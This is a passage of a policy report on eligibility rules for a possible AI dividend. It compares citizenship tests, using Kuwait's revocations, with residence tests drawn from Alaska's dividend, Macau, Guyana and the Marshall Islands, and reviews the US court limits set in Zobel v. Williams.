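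Kuwait has a reputation as the most democratic country in the Gulf, according to *Stateless In Kuwait* (Alkatheri, 2026), but it also has more than 90,000 stateless people. They are called the Bidoon, from the Arabic for "without". Many descend from tribes that moved between what are now Kuwait, Iraq and Saudi Arabia, and they have trouble getting documents, schooling, health care and work. Their situation is evidence against the argument that citizenship records are clear. The historian Farah al-Naqib, cited in New Lines Magazine, found that when the state decided who was Kuwaiti, townspeople could show birth certificates and land deeds, but Bedouin herders, whose families might have been there as long, often had nothing on paper. Corruption made the records less reliable. By one anonymous account in the magazine, a stateless shepherd gave an official three sheep, and the official put the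 shepherd's photograph on a missing man's completed application.

### Kuwait's withdrawals

In March 2024 Kuwait began reopening those files. A new emir, Meshal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, had taken power in December 2023 and dissolved parliament in February. The first decree, on 4 March, revoked the citizenship of 11 people. The interior minister, Fahad Yusuf al-Sabah, later said that officials would review every citizen's file, including those of ministers and members of parliament (The National, 2025).

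The best running count of people stripped of Kuwaiti citizenship comes from the Newsroom Initiative, an independent tracker that adds up the names in the country's official gazette. By 15 April 2026 it had reached 71,059, or 4.6% of citizens. ARY News' *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 2,193 in new decrees* lists three later batches totalling 1,754 people. Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026) adds at least 415 in October, reportedly including the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar, and Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) adds another 33 on 6 December. These add up to more than 73,000, and the real total is probably higher because this sum leaves out any decrees between May and October. The interior minister put the figure at close to 50,000 in August 2025, and the committee in charge has since stopped giving totals.

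When a named person loses their nationality, their wife, children and grandchildren can lose theirs too if they hold it through that person. *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements* (Stockwood, 2026), a report for the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, estimates that 250,000 to 300,000 people are affected when dependants are included, which would be 16% to 19% of all citizens. The population register doesn't yet show a loss that large. According to The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait population rises to 5.23 million as expat numbers surge*, the number of citizens fell by about 5,040 in 2025. National populations in the Gulf have been growing by 2% to 3% a year, so Kuwait might otherwise have gained 31,000 to 47,000 citizens. The shortfall is therefore about 36,000 to 52,000, much closer to the counts of named people than to 250,000. The register may lag, though, and many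 dependants may still be waiting to hear.

Officials cite fraud, forgery and concealed second nationalities as their reasons. The minister has said the aim is to rectify "detected irregularities". According to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, Kuwait's representative told the UN Human Rights Council that the government was correcting a technical error after 40 years. The authorities opened a hotline for reporting suspected forgers, which some Kuwaitis used for blackmail, and began using DNA tests to check claims of descent.

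Some of the cases are surely fraud, given how officials once handled the files. But New Lines Magazine found that most of the people affected had become citizens legally. They were mainly foreign women who had given up their own nationality to take their husbands', people the state had honoured for exceptional service, and children of Kuwaiti mothers and foreign fathers. About 31,700 wives lost their citizenship in under two months, starting in December 2024.

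A person who loses Kuwaiti nationality can also lose access to bank accounts, schooling, health care, state jobs, pensions and social support, which Stockwood says all depend on a valid identity document. Many of these people have no other nationality, and the government expects them to recover an old one or find a new one within a year. Kuwaiti courts have treated citizenship as a matter for the state alone, so they have little prospect of appeal. One Bidoon man told New Lines Magazine that he thought he was better off than the newly stateless because he had had years to adapt.

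### How far oil explains it

There is some evidence that the motive is to protect oil wealth. In 2025, Kuwait's foreign population grew by about 255,000 while the number of citizens fell, and Al-Monitor reports that the government is trying to attract wealthy foreigners as residents. Simple dislike of foreigners would not explain this. The government seems content to have more people in the country as long as they have no claim on the state. Nativist campaigners have also openly accused Bedouin tribes of hiding Saudi nationality to seize Kuwait's wealth.

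Saving money doesn't explain the policy very well, however. Removing 4.6% of citizens leaves about 5% more for each of the others, which is a small gain for such an upheaval. The government has also let some of the foreign wives keep their jobs and be treated much like Kuwaitis, and the minister said that women would get their privileges back only if their security file was clean. A government trying to save money would not have let them keep or regain these benefits, so the policy looks more like an attempt to control people.

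Oil wealth also doesn't explain the timing of Kuwait's policy changes. The country was already rich from oil in 1994, when its parliament reclassified the children of naturalised citizens as Kuwaitis by origin, and it was still rich when the present emir reversed the policy. The fight has long been about votes. The drafters of the 1962 constitution promised naturalised citizens equality in trade and education but refused to let them stand for parliament. Over the next decade, a member of the ruling family who wanted to succeed as emir registered many Bedouins as citizens by origin to build a loyal bloc. Their share of voters rose from 21% in 1963 to 45% in 1975, according to the political scientist Jill Crystal. Tribal politicians later became the core of the opposition, and the present emir has complained in speeches about both parliament and the citizenship files.

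Some withdrawals of citizenship are plainly political. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights reports that the minister threatened the father of a dissident, Fawaz al-Kathiri, five times before the family lost its nationality. Norway, by contrast, has a far larger oil fund than most Gulf states and still lets immigrants naturalise after some years. Oil probably made Kuwaiti citizenship valuable enough that a ruler could punish people by taking it away, and politics probably decided who was targeted.

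An American dividend of $1,100 a year would give a government much less leverage than a Kuwaiti state job, home and pension do. The danger would grow with the payment, which might become a large part of many people's income if AI took their jobs. A legislature could limit the risk by writing a rule that requires payments to continue until a court has finally ruled that a person is not a citizen, and that bars the government from cutting off children and spouses over one person's fraud. US law already requires the government to prove its case in court before taking away a naturalised person's citizenship. Early signs of trouble would be proposals for different grades of citizen, a sudden slowdown in naturalisations, or officials who stop publishing the numbers, as Kuwait's did. A large population with no route to citizenship can also lead to unrest.

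### Families of mixed status

Many families include both citizens and non-citizens, so basing eligibility on the household rather than the individual can accidentally exclude citizens. This happened with the United States' pandemic stimulus payments in 2020. Regardless of citizenship, the payments went to people who met an income limit, counted as residents or citizens for tax purposes, and had a Social Security number valid for work. Permanent residents and many visa holders have such a number. Immigrants without legal status generally don't, and those who pay income tax use a different identification number.

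Under the first law, in March 2020, a married couple filing a joint tax return got nothing if either spouse lacked a Social Security number, unless one of them was in the armed forces. Their children got nothing either, even those who were citizens. In December 2020 Congress made the spouse with a number, and any children who had one, eligible for the second payment and retroactively for the first. The change covered an estimated 3 million citizens and legal immigrants whom the first law had excluded. It still left out children whose parents both lacked numbers, but the third payment, in March 2021, covered them.

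Suppose two families each have two children who are citizens. In the first, the mother is a citizen and the father has no Social Security number. In the second, neither parent has one.

| Payment | One parent with a number | Neither parent with a number |
|---|---|---|
| First, original rule | $0 | $0 |
| First, after the change | $2,200 | $0 |
| Second | $1,800 | $0 |
| Third | $4,200 | $2,800 |

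The nationality of the four citizen children in these families never changed, but whether they were paid depended on their parents' paperwork and on which month's law applied. The original rule may have appealed to legislators who didn't want any money to reach immigrants without legal status, since a payment to a child also reaches the parents, but it withheld that money from citizens.

A dividend law can avoid the problem by giving each person a separate entitlement. If the citizens-only payment were $1,110, the first family would then receive $3,330 and the second $2,220. But a parent or guardian would have to collect the children's share, and a mother without legal status would have to give the government her address to claim for her child. In 2025 the US tax authority agreed to pass some taxpayers' addresses to immigration officers, a plan that was challenged in court. Some parents will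 reasonably decide that $1,110 isn't worth the risk. If that happened, the unclaimed payments would be concentrated among citizen children in immigrant neighbourhoods. Paying into an account that the child can open at 18 would help, but the family couldn't use that money for current expenses such as rent.

### Citizens abroad

Guyana, which has become rich from oil since production began in 2019, planned in October 2024 to grant 200,000 Guyanese dollars to each household. Before it paid anyone, people pointed out that young adults without their own household would miss out, and the government switched to 100,000 dollars, about US$478, for each adult citizen (Taipei Times, 2024).

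Citizens living abroad qualified too, but only if they came to Guyana. Vice President Bharrat Jagdeo said there was "no residency requirement" but ruled out paying people overseas or letting relatives collect for them (Chabrol, 2024, *Overseas-based Guyanese eligible for cash grants if in Guyana*). The registration app was to include a geolocator to confirm applicants' location, Guyana Inquirer reported. The government paid a second grant of the same size in 2026 and still required people to be in the country to register (Guyana's Department of Public Information, *Online portal for Govt's $100,000 Cash Grant now live*). This time it began with bank transfers, then added visits to remote communities and, according to NCN Guyana, cheques for people without accounts.

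The presence requirement spares officials from checking identity documents in New York or Toronto, but it arbitrarily favors citizens abroad who were already planning a trip home. If a return flight from New York costs $600, someone who flies home just to collect $478 loses $122, while someone who was going home for Christmas anyway gets the whole $478 for an hour's effort. A student overseas who can't travel during the registration period gets nothing. Kaieteur News (2024) published a letter in December from one such student, who complained that the government had promised to include Guyanese abroad without explaining how.

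The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, pays a basic income called Enra to citizens who live there. The first payment, in November 2025, was $201.92 for each of 33,119 people, including children (Johnson, 2025, *Marshall Islands abuzz over universal basic income program*). The money, about $6.6 million a quarter, comes from a trust fund that the United States finances under a treaty called the Compact of Free Association.

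The second payment fell to about $160 because a fixed sum was divided among more people. By March 2026 some 40,610 people had registered, 23% more than in November. The programme had paused new registrations to give latecomers time to gather their documents, so much of the rise was probably people who had been entitled all along. Johnson (2026) reported that the World Bank then added $1.6 million a quarter, which brought the May payment back to $200. The government that runs the first AI dividend should expect registrations to rise in the same way, and could base its first payment on the number of people entitled rather than the number registered.

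For the May payment, the Marshall Islands also began matching its list against immigration records. It removed anyone who had been abroad for more than 90 days, except students, diplomats, medical patients and their escorts. The check removed about 410 of 41,355 people, or 1%. *Beyond Cash*, a UN Development Programme article by Nematova and Ryu, reports that 40,714 people received $215.85 each in August. Few countries could easily copy this method, because few have such a small population and so few entry and exit points. But the exemptions address the Guyanese student's complaint and add little work.

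RNZ's *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration* indicates that one aim of Enra is to slow emigration. The population fell from 53,158 in 2011 to 42,418 in 2021, largely because Marshallese can live and work in the United States under the Compact. Nematova and Ryu regard the effect on migration as an open question. Paying citizens abroad would weaken any reason the payment gives people to stay, and it would reduce payments at home far more than in the United States. If 30,000 Marshallese abroad had joined the March list, the payment would have dropped from $160 to about $93. Including five million Americans abroad would reduce everyone else's payment by only $17 a year. The United States also has a way to find and pay its citizens abroad, since it already requires them to file tax returns, and it sent them stimulus payments in 2020 and 2021.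 A country with a small diaspora and good records can afford to pay citizens everywhere, while one with a large diaspora may have to choose between a meaningful payment at home and a token one for all.

### When two countries pay the same person

If several countries paid AI dividends, some people would qualify in two of them and others in none. Take a South Korean citizen who lives in Ohio. The result depends on how the two countries' rules fit together:

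| US rule | Korean rule | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens only | Citizens only, including those abroad | South Korea |
| Residents | Residents | United States |
| Residents | Citizens only, including those abroad | Both |
| Citizens only | Residents | Neither |

A citizen of one country who lives in another gets one payment if both countries use the same kind of rule, and two payments or none if the rules differ. People with both nationalities can collect twice even if both countries pay only citizens.

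It isn't obviously wrong for a dual citizen to collect dividends from two countries. A person can own shares in two companies and be paid by both, and a dual citizen can make the same argument about belonging to two countries. The case against a second payment is stronger if the dividend is meant as one person's fair share of what AI produces, or as a replacement for lost wages, since both countries would then be replacing the same wages.

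The Marshall Islands has tried banning double payments in a pension and disability scheme separate from Enra. The Nitijela's *RMI Social Support Scheme (Amendment) Act 2025* excludes anyone who receives a pension from another jurisdiction. It also requires a year's residence and stops payment after a month abroad, except for government medical referrals. Officials can't normally see foreign pension records, so the ban depends on people being honest. The act backs it up with audits, anonymous reporting, and fines of up to $5,000 or a year in prison.

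If two countries both adopted such a ban, each could refuse a dual citizen because of the entitlement in the other. The countries would need to agree on which pays first. Tax treaties settle a similar question based first on where a person has a permanent home, then on where their personal and economic ties are closer, then on where they usually live, and only then on nationality. A dividend agreement could use the same order and let the other country make up any difference. South Korea might then pay a dual citizen living in Seoul the $114 that analysts calculated for the K-Bonus, and the United States might pay the remaining $981 of a $1,095 American dividend.

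The United States would gain little from preventing double payments, at least at first. Even if another country also paid all 5 million US citizens abroad, cutting them off entirely would give everyone else about $17 each a year, and an offset like the one above would save much less. The treaty could reasonably wait until other countries' dividends are large enough to matter.

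## Paying residents: writing and enforcing a residence test

A residence rule would pay the Filipino nurse in Ohio but not the man who left Ohio as a baby and grew up in France. The best reason for it is that a country's residents bear most of the costs that its AI dividend would help with. They lose jobs to AI and pay taxes there, and they pay more for electricity if data centres push up the price. An American in Lisbon may also lose a job to AI, but Portugal would have to support that person.

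The rule also gives officials less power over people. Cancelling someone's nationality, as Kuwait has done on a large scale, wouldn't by itself stop the payment, though a government could still cancel a foreigner's visa.

A residence rule fits the ownership argument less well, and it requires officials to check every year where people live. Alaska has done this since 1982 and now handles about 670,000 applications a year, so its records are the best guide to what a residence test involves.

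### How the Alaska dividend works

Alaska's voters set up the Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of the state's oil income. The legislature's first plan, in 1980, would have paid adults $50 for each year they had lived in Alaska since 1959, but the US Supreme Court struck it down in *Zobel v. Williams*. The state switched to equal payments and sent the first cheques, for $1,000, in June 1982, according to the *Historical Timeline* of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, which runs the programme. Payments now start each October, and a baby gets as much as an adult.

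| 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $992 | $1,114 | $3,284 | $1,312 | $1,702 | $1,000 | $1,200 |

The 2022 payment included $662 of energy relief. The 2026 payment included $200 of it, as the division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) explains.

Until 2016 a formula set the amount by dividing roughly half of the fund's average yearly income among the recipients. That year Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the dividend money, and the state's supreme court let the veto stand. Politicians have set the amount ever since. In 2025 the old formula would have given about $3,800 a person, Fortune (2025) reported, and the governor asked for roughly $3,900. The legislature chose $1,000, the smallest payment in the state's history when adjusted for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

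Most of the payout from Alaska's Permanent Fund now goes to public services. The fund was worth $83 billion in 2025 and covers 50% to 60% of state operations, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The 2025 dividend was expected to cost $685 million, about 0.83% of the fund. If Congress paid out the same share of the example fund in cash and spent the rest of the payout on services, each US resident would get about $170 a year instead of $1,030. The Juneau Empire also reports that Alaska's legislators have approved bigger dividends in election years, and they did so again in 2026. A national fund would face the same pressures, because Sanders's bill also lets Congress decide each year how to use the money.

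### What an applicant has to show

**Applying on time.** To be paid in Alaska, each person, or a parent on a child's behalf, has to apply between 1 January and 31 March. The deadline is strict. In August 2025 the Alaska Office of Administrative Hearings (2025), which hears appeals against the division, upheld the denial of a woman who had been sick and whose application was postmarked one day late.

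**The qualifying year.** The Alaska Statutes' *Sec. 43.23.005. Eligibility* (2024) requires an applicant to have been a resident for the whole of the previous calendar year and to still be one on the day of applying. The legislature first set this period at six months. It went up to 24 months in 1989, came down to 12 after a court ruling, and became a calendar year in 1993. Using the calendar year is simple for officials, but the real wait depends on the month someone arrives. A person who settles in late December can get a first payment about 21 months later, while a person who arrives in early January waits about 33 months.

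Alaska defines a resident as someone who is physically in the state and intends to stay indefinitely and make a home there. Officials can't observe intent, so they look for ties to Alaska and to other places. The Alaska Administrative Code's *Establishing and maintaining Alaska residency* requires a person to have taken at least one step beyond living in the state to become a resident before the qualifying year starts. Things that temporary residents routinely do don't count as evidence on their own. Someone who already knows when they will leave and where they will go is not eligible.

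Alaska has these rules because it has many temporary workers. Legislators who wanted the two-year period wrote in their findings for the Alaska Legislature that the state had one of the country's highest proportions of transients. An intent test separates a seasonal fisheries worker from a neighbour who has settled, but it also penalises honest applicants. In *In the Matter of J. Q*, a case before the Alaska Office of Administrative Hearings, the applicant had stated on the form that he was outside Alaska and didn't intend to remain a resident. An applicant with the same plans who ticked the other box might have been paid.

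**Days away.** A resident can spend up to 180 days of the year outside Alaska for any reason. Beyond that, the person needs one of 16 listed excuses, which include full-time study, military service, medical treatment, caring for a dying relative, serving in Congress, the Peace Corps and training with the US Olympic team. The excuses come with a smaller allowance for other absences:

| Reason for being away | Other days allowed |
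|---|---|
| None of the listed reasons | 180 in total |
| Military service only | 180 on top of the service |
| Full-time study, with or without military service | 120 on top |
| Most other listed reasons | 45 on top |

Everyone must also have spent 72 hours in a row in Alaska at some point in the previous two years. After five years of long absences, the division presumes that a person has left for good. To rebut this, the person must give strong evidence that they are still a resident and spent at least 30 days in Alaska over the five years. Under its *Absence Guidelines*, the division counts the day someone leaves as a day in Alaska and the day they return as a day away.

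To use any of the 16 excuses for absence, a person must have lived in Alaska for six months before leaving. A soldier named Heller arrived on 17 June 2005, registered to vote, got an Alaska driving licence and changed his military records to show Alaska as his home. The army sent him to Iraq from 14 August until December 2006. The Alaska Supreme Court held that he did not meet the absence rules because he had been in Alaska for only two months.

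Certain acts disqualify a person from that year's dividend, regardless of intent. They include keeping a principal home in another state, taking a permanent full-time job there, registering to vote there, paying resident tuition, getting a resident hunting licence, and signing a will that names another state as home. Some have exceptions, mostly for people who are away for an approved reason or who correct a mistaken tax return.

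*In the Matter of L.F*, decided by the Alaska Office of Administrative Hearings in December 2025, concerned a couple who had spent a few months in North Carolina while the husband had medical treatment. When they filled out paperwork for driving licences there, the state registered them to vote. They said they hadn't meant to register. The judge accepted that this might be true but ruled that it made no difference. The wife got no 2024 dividend, and the husband had to repay the $1,702 he had already received. Since 2017, Alaska has similarly registered eligible dividend applicants to vote unless they opt out.

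In Alaska, a parent, guardian or other authorised adult applies for a child, and a baby born to an eligible parent qualifies without living through a full qualifying year. *In the Matter of L Q & C and M Q (Minors)*, a decision of the Alaska Office of Administrative Hearings, found that a mother's immigration status made her ineligible and also prevented her from sponsoring her two daughters. A national law could exclude eligible children in mixed-status families in the same way unless it let any parent apply for them, whatever the parent's own status.

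People sentenced for a felony during the qualifying year get no dividend. Neither do people who spent any of that year in prison for a felony, or for a misdemeanour if they had a prior felony or two prior misdemeanours. This rule has nothing to do with residence, since prisoners are easy to locate. Since September 2026, people whose convictions a court later threw out can ask the division to review the dividends they missed.

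**Non-citizens.** Permanent residents, refugees and people who have been granted asylum qualify for Alaska's dividend on the same terms as citizens. Other non-citizens who are in Alaska legally, such as people on temporary visas, can qualify if their immigration status allows them to intend to remain. That rule came from a 2001 Alaska Supreme Court case about two immigrants whom the state had refused because it thought they couldn't legally intend to stay. The Permanent Fund Dividend Division therefore excludes anyone whose visa required them to declare that they had a home in another country, according to its *Immigration* page. A Marshall Islander who settles in Alaska under the Compact of Free Association may qualify there at about the time their payments from Enra, the Marshall Islands' program, stop.

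The status must also have been in place before the qualifying year began. *In the Matter of N. & W. L. and X. L. (Minor)*, a 2026 decision of the Alaska Office of Administrative Hearings, concerned a family that arrived on student visas in 2022 and applied for asylum that November. The government granted it in February 2025. Because the 2025 qualifying year had already begun, the family's first possible qualifying year is 2026 and their first possible payment is in October 2027, about five years after they arrived. Most of that delay came from the federal asylum queue, which the family couldn't control.

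### Three applicants

Suppose a student from Fairbanks attends college in Oregon. She flies out on 4 January 2026, studies full-time until 12 June, works a summer job there until 21 September, studies again, and flies home on 12 December. She has spent 241 days studying and 101 days in Oregon for other reasons. The 101 days are under the limit of 120, so she gets the 2027 dividend unless she has done one of the disqualifying acts.

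Now suppose she drops a course in the spring and becomes a part-time student from 30 March. The 75 days from then on no longer count as study, and neither does the nine-day spring break before them, because a break counts only when the student is full-time before and after it. She now has 185 days of other absence and gets nothing, although her days in Oregon have not changed.

A real student lost her dividend in much this way in the Alaska Office of Administrative Hearings' *In the Matter of N. N*. She had 144 days of other absence, including part-time study and 54 days of soccer training with her college team. The judge wrote that she still seemed to be an Alaska resident. She would have been under the limit if the soccer had counted as study.

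The second applicant is a Mexican engineer who starts work in Anchorage in September 2025 on an H-1B, a visa for skilled workers that lets the holder seek permanent residence. Her employer begins a green card application for her in November. That step allows 2026 to be her qualifying year, and her first payment comes in October 2027. If she had a TN visa instead, which a trade agreement offers to Canadian and Mexican professionals, she would get nothing for as long as she held it. TN visas are for people who plan to leave when the work ends, even though they can keep renewing them.

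*In the Matter of H. D.*, a decision of the Alaska Office of Administrative Hearings, concerns a Canadian who started a job in 2007 on an H-1B visa and qualified for the dividend after winning an appeal. The H-1B ran out after six years, and he moved to a TN visa to keep the same job. The division refused his next dividend application. The judge believed that he planned to stay in Alaska but found that federal law did not allow him to intend to stay.

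The third case is a family of four from Ohio, all citizens, who move to Anchorage in March 2026, rent a house and register their car. They weren't residents in January 2026, so their qualifying year is 2027. They apply in early 2028, and the state pays them that October, 31 months after they arrived. If they had moved and registered the car by 31 December 2025, they would have been paid a year earlier. Arriving a few weeks later costs them $4,800 at the 2026 rate, or about $4,100 with the example fund. If they have another baby in November 2027, the baby also gets the October 2028 payment, at 11 months old.

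By contrast, an Air National Guard officer who moved from Alaska to Florida in 2019 was still eligible for the 2024 dividend because he was on military service. There are decent reasons for each rule, but together they are hard to defend as a way of finding out who lives in the state, since Alaska will pay this officer and refuse a man who has worked in Alaska for eight years.

### Refusals, appeals and fraud

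The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) gives these figures for 2023:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications received | 674,728 |
| Marked for review | 181,499 |
| Refused after review | 23,388 |
| First-stage appeals decided | 2,944 |
| First-stage appeals that the applicant won | 1,616 |
| Formal hearing cases closed | 192 |
| Formal hearing cases that ended in payment | 99 |
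| Tips about fraud | 420 |
| Fraud convictions | 28 |

Staff reviewed 27% of applications more closely, and three-quarters of those applicants turned out to be eligible. Staff refused 3.5% of all applications. More than half of the people who appealed won, with higher shares in 2021 (71%) and 2022 (66%).

This high reversal rate can't be applied to all refusals, because only about one refusal in eight led to an appeal decision, and people with good evidence are more likely to appeal. Some reversals also come from late paperwork. Under the Alaska Administrative Code's *Proof of eligibility*, the division refuses people who don't answer its questions within 30 days, but it may consider the same answers on appeal. At least about 7% of refusals were wrong or premature. The true figure is probably higher, since an appeal costs $25 unless the applicant is poor enough for a waiver, and some people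 will give up.

The officer in Florida was the applicant in *In the Matter of L. X. and N. X. (Minor)*, another decision of the Alaska Office of Administrative Hearings. A payroll clerk had entered Florida as his legal home by mistake. The division then accused him of lying on the application, which asked whether he had claimed residence elsewhere "for tax purposes". He had truthfully answered no, because Florida has no income tax. The regulation that the question was supposed to reflect didn't contain the phrase "for tax purposes". The division also credited his son with only 28 of the 30 days he needed in Alaska, because it missed a 2023 trip when the boy got a learner's permit there. State investigators opened a criminal case, and the father agreed to pay restitution to avoid a charge. The judge reversed both refusals in 2025.

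Detected fraud is small by comparison. Of the 420 tips in 2023, investigators cleared 265, found fraud in 145 that they sent back to the division, and referred 10 to prosecutors. Courts ordered $80,144 in restitution. The most productive check relied on the postal service, which tells the division when an applicant's change of address doesn't match the address on file. In 2023 it flagged 839 applications, and the division refused 486 of them. This check and a smaller one on out-of-state postmarks saved $653,376, less than 0.1% of the money paid out. Some fraud is unrelated to residence. Alaska Native News' *Pennsylvania man pleads guilty, receives prison time for 2022 PFD fraud scheme* reported that a man went to prison for a scheme involving stolen identities and the 2022 dividend.

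Nobody knows how many false claims succeed, but Alaska's early dividends suggest that many could under a loose test. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* shows that the state paid 470,897 people in 1982, when its estimated population was 464,300. A poor population estimate may explain part of that gap, and some recipients had probably lived in Alaska for six months and then left. The state paid 98% of the population in 1987 and 90% in 1990, by which time it had lengthened the residence period, excluded felons and required people to spend time in Alaska. In 2024 it paid 84%.

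The number of people who never apply matters more than the number refused. In 2024 about 117,000 more people lived in Alaska than received a dividend, and about 75,000 more lived there than applied. Many of those who didn't apply must have been newcomers, prisoners or visa holders who knew they would get nothing, but others presumably missed the deadline or didn't know how to apply. The division's statistics don't separate these groups. A country that wants to pay everyone entitled should measure the gap between residents and applicants, because refusals and appeals won't reveal it.

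The division's running costs were $8.7 million in 2023, or about $14 for each person paid. At the same rates, a dividend for 340 million US residents would cost about $4.7 billion a year to run, a little over 1% of the example fund's payout, and would involve 91 million reviews, 12 million refusals and 1.5 million first-stage appeals. These figures are probably too high for a country, because Alaska has to distinguish its residents from other Americans, who can come and go without showing a passport. A national government has border records, and a much smaller share of its people live elsewhere for part of the year.

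### Macau's change of rule

Macau, a Chinese city with its own government and large casino revenues, has paid its residents a yearly sum since 2008. Permanent residents get 10,000 patacas (about $1,240) and non-permanent residents get 6,000 (about $745). Foreign workers on work permits don't hold resident identity cards and get nothing.

For 17 years, Macau's government paid every resident cardholder wherever they lived, as Wong (2025) reported in *Govt revamps wealth-sharing scheme, requires 183-day-minimum-stay*. This was cheap to run and hard to get wrong, but it paid people who had moved away years before. In 2025 the government began to require that recipients had spent at least 183 days in Macau during the previous year, and it kept the rule for 2026. Marques (2025), in *Gov't enforces restrictions on cash handouts*, attributes the change to a public outcry over spending public money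 on people who didn't live in the city full-time.

The new rule had exceptions from the start. People under 22 don't have to meet the day count if a parent qualifies, and neither do people who receive disability payments. Others can ask the government to count days elsewhere as days in Macau for one of eight reasons, including studying at a university abroad, a hospital stay, and working abroad to support family in Macau, according to Macao News' *Government clarifies exceptions to Macao's new Wealth Partaking Scheme rule* (2025). The reasons also include living, working or studying in Hengqin, in neighbouring mainland China, and being over 65 and living anywhere on the mainland. A Macau pensioner who has retired to Guangzhou can therefore still be paid, but one who has retired to Lisbon presumably can't. People whom the day count wrongly excludes have until the end of 2028 to claim the 2025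 payment, which is much longer than Alaska allows.

A country unsure about paying recent arrivals could copy Macau's two-tier payment as a compromise. Suppose the United States paid its 25 million non-citizens 60% of what it paid citizens. Compared with equal payments of $1,030, each citizen would get about $30 more, or $1,060, and each non-citizen about $395 less, or $635. That would be very unfair to non-citizens for such a small gain to the majority, and officials would still have to check everyone's status. Citizens would gain more in a place like Kuwait, where most residents are non-citizens. Macau's line also differs from a citizenship line, because a non-permanent resident can usually become permanent after seven years.

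### Counting days, judging intent or trusting a register

Alaska and Macau require nearly the same minimum number of days of residence. A resident who uses all 180 days away from Alaska is still there for 185 days, and Macau requires 183. Alaska also judges intent. Many European countries could avoid both counting days and judging intent by relying on population registers, in which everyone has to record a home address. Macau's old card rule was a weaker version of a register, because the card didn't lapse when someone moved.

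| Test | Who may get paid wrongly | Who may be refused wrongly | What officials look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting days | Someone with a home abroad who spends just over half the year in the country | A resident whose job is mostly abroad | Border records, boarding passes, card receipts |
| Judging intent | Someone who has left for good but keeps the right paperwork | Someone who makes a paperwork mistake, or whose visa forbids an intention to stay | Voter rolls, tax returns, wills, a spouse's residence |
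| Trusting a register | Someone who moved away and never told the register | Someone who lives there but can't register, such as a subtenant whose landlord refuses | Address records |

Judging intent is the most intrusive of these. An Alaskan married to someone who isn't an eligible resident has to document an intention to stay despite the spouse. A person who has to prove 72 hours in the state may have to send the government boarding passes or credit card statements. Judging intent is also the least consistent. The Harrod family had been away from Alaska since 1992. According to an Alaska Supreme Court opinion, the revenue department first refused them a 2001 dividend, then decided that they did intend to return, but refused them for 2002 and 2003 because it thought they didn't. Griffin (2012), in *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend and Membership*, argues that in cases like these the state's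 judges in effect decide who is an insider and who is an outsider. Alaska uses bright-line rules, such as the one on voter registration, to try to avoid such judgements, but these rules lead to refusals like the North Carolina couple's.

A day count is more predictable, but it requires a record of each person's movements, which is easier to keep for a city with a few border gates than for a large country with long land borders. It also creates a cliff at the threshold, so an unusual number of people with 183 to 190 days is one sign of abuse. A register is the cheapest and least intrusive test where a good one exists. Its errors build up slowly, and the sign is that the number of people paid gradually rises above the census count. The United States has no register, and creating one just to pay a dividend would be a large and unpopular project.

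For a national dividend, the intent test seems the easiest part to drop. Alaska needs it partly because any American can come for the summer without permission. A national government already decides which foreigners may enter and for how long, so it could pay anyone who has lived in the country lawfully for a year, whatever their visa implies about their plans. Under that rule, H. D. would have qualified in every year he worked in Alaska. The government would also pay some people who leave soon afterwards, perhaps one or two payments each.

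Officials could pay most people using records they already hold, such as tax returns, payroll reports and school enrolment, and count a person's days in the country only where those records conflict. An out-of-state or foreign voter registration would be a reason to ask questions rather than to refuse payment automatically. People who appear in few records, such as the homeless and some of the very old, would need a way to apply in person.

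Tax could also make false claims less attractive. Alaska has no income tax, so pretending to live there adds nothing to a person's tax bill. Elsewhere, a person who claims a dividend as a resident could be made to pay tax as one. US law already counts days to decide which foreigners are tax residents. It adds this year's days to a third of last year's and a sixth of those from the year before, and generally treats people who reach 183 as residents. Someone who spends 122 days in the country every year just reaches that total, so the dividend would need a stricter count, but anyone who met the stricter one would owe US tax on their worldwide income. This would deter US citizens abroad less, because they owe US tax anyway. But many of them exclude their foreign wages by declaring that they live abroad or spent at least 330 days of a 12-month period outside the country. The tax authority could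 refuse the dividend to anyone who makes that declaration for the same year.

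## What courts allow: waiting periods and the exclusion of foreigners

A court can strike down an eligibility rule after payments have begun, so a legislature needs to know the legal limits before it writes the rule. In the United States, the limits depend mainly on which government pays. States must treat new arrivals and lawful immigrants much like everyone else, while Congress has wide freedom to favour citizens. In the European Union, national governments must pay workers from other member states on the same terms as their own. No court has ruled on an AI dividend, but past lawsuits over Alaska's oil dividend show how courts would treat many of the arguments.

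### Paying more to people who have lived there longer

Alaska's first dividend plan would have paid adults according to their years of residence, with $50 for someone who had lived there for one year and $1,050 for someone who had lived there since statehood in 1959. The Zobels, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued, and in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the plan was unconstitutional.

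Alaska gave three reasons for paying long-standing residents more. It would encourage people to stay. It would make them careful with the fund, because people who expected to share its future income equally with many newcomers would want high returns now and accept risky investments to get them. And it would reward residents for their past contributions.

The Court applied its most lenient test, which most laws pass. It requires only that a rule rationally serve a legitimate purpose. The majority held that encouraging people to stay and protecting the fund could not justify extra money for the 21 years before the law existed. A payment announced in 1980 could not have influenced anyone's decision to stay in 1965. The majority also held that rewarding past contributions was not a legitimate purpose, because a state could then set university tuition, taxes or access to government jobs by length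 of residence and sort its citizens into a growing number of permanent classes.

The reward argument would have some appeal for an AI dividend, since long-standing residents paid for much of the research behind the technology. If the example fund paid people in proportion to their years of residence, and the average was 38 years, each year would be worth about $27. A 60-year-old lifelong resident would get about $1,625, a 20-year-old lifelong resident $540, and an immigrant in their first year $27. The rule would give little to young adults, who have the most working years ahead of them in an economy with AI, or to recent immigrants, including engineers who helped build the AI companies. An Alaskan legislator made a similar point in 1980, noting that the state couldn't have built its oil pipeline without newcomers.

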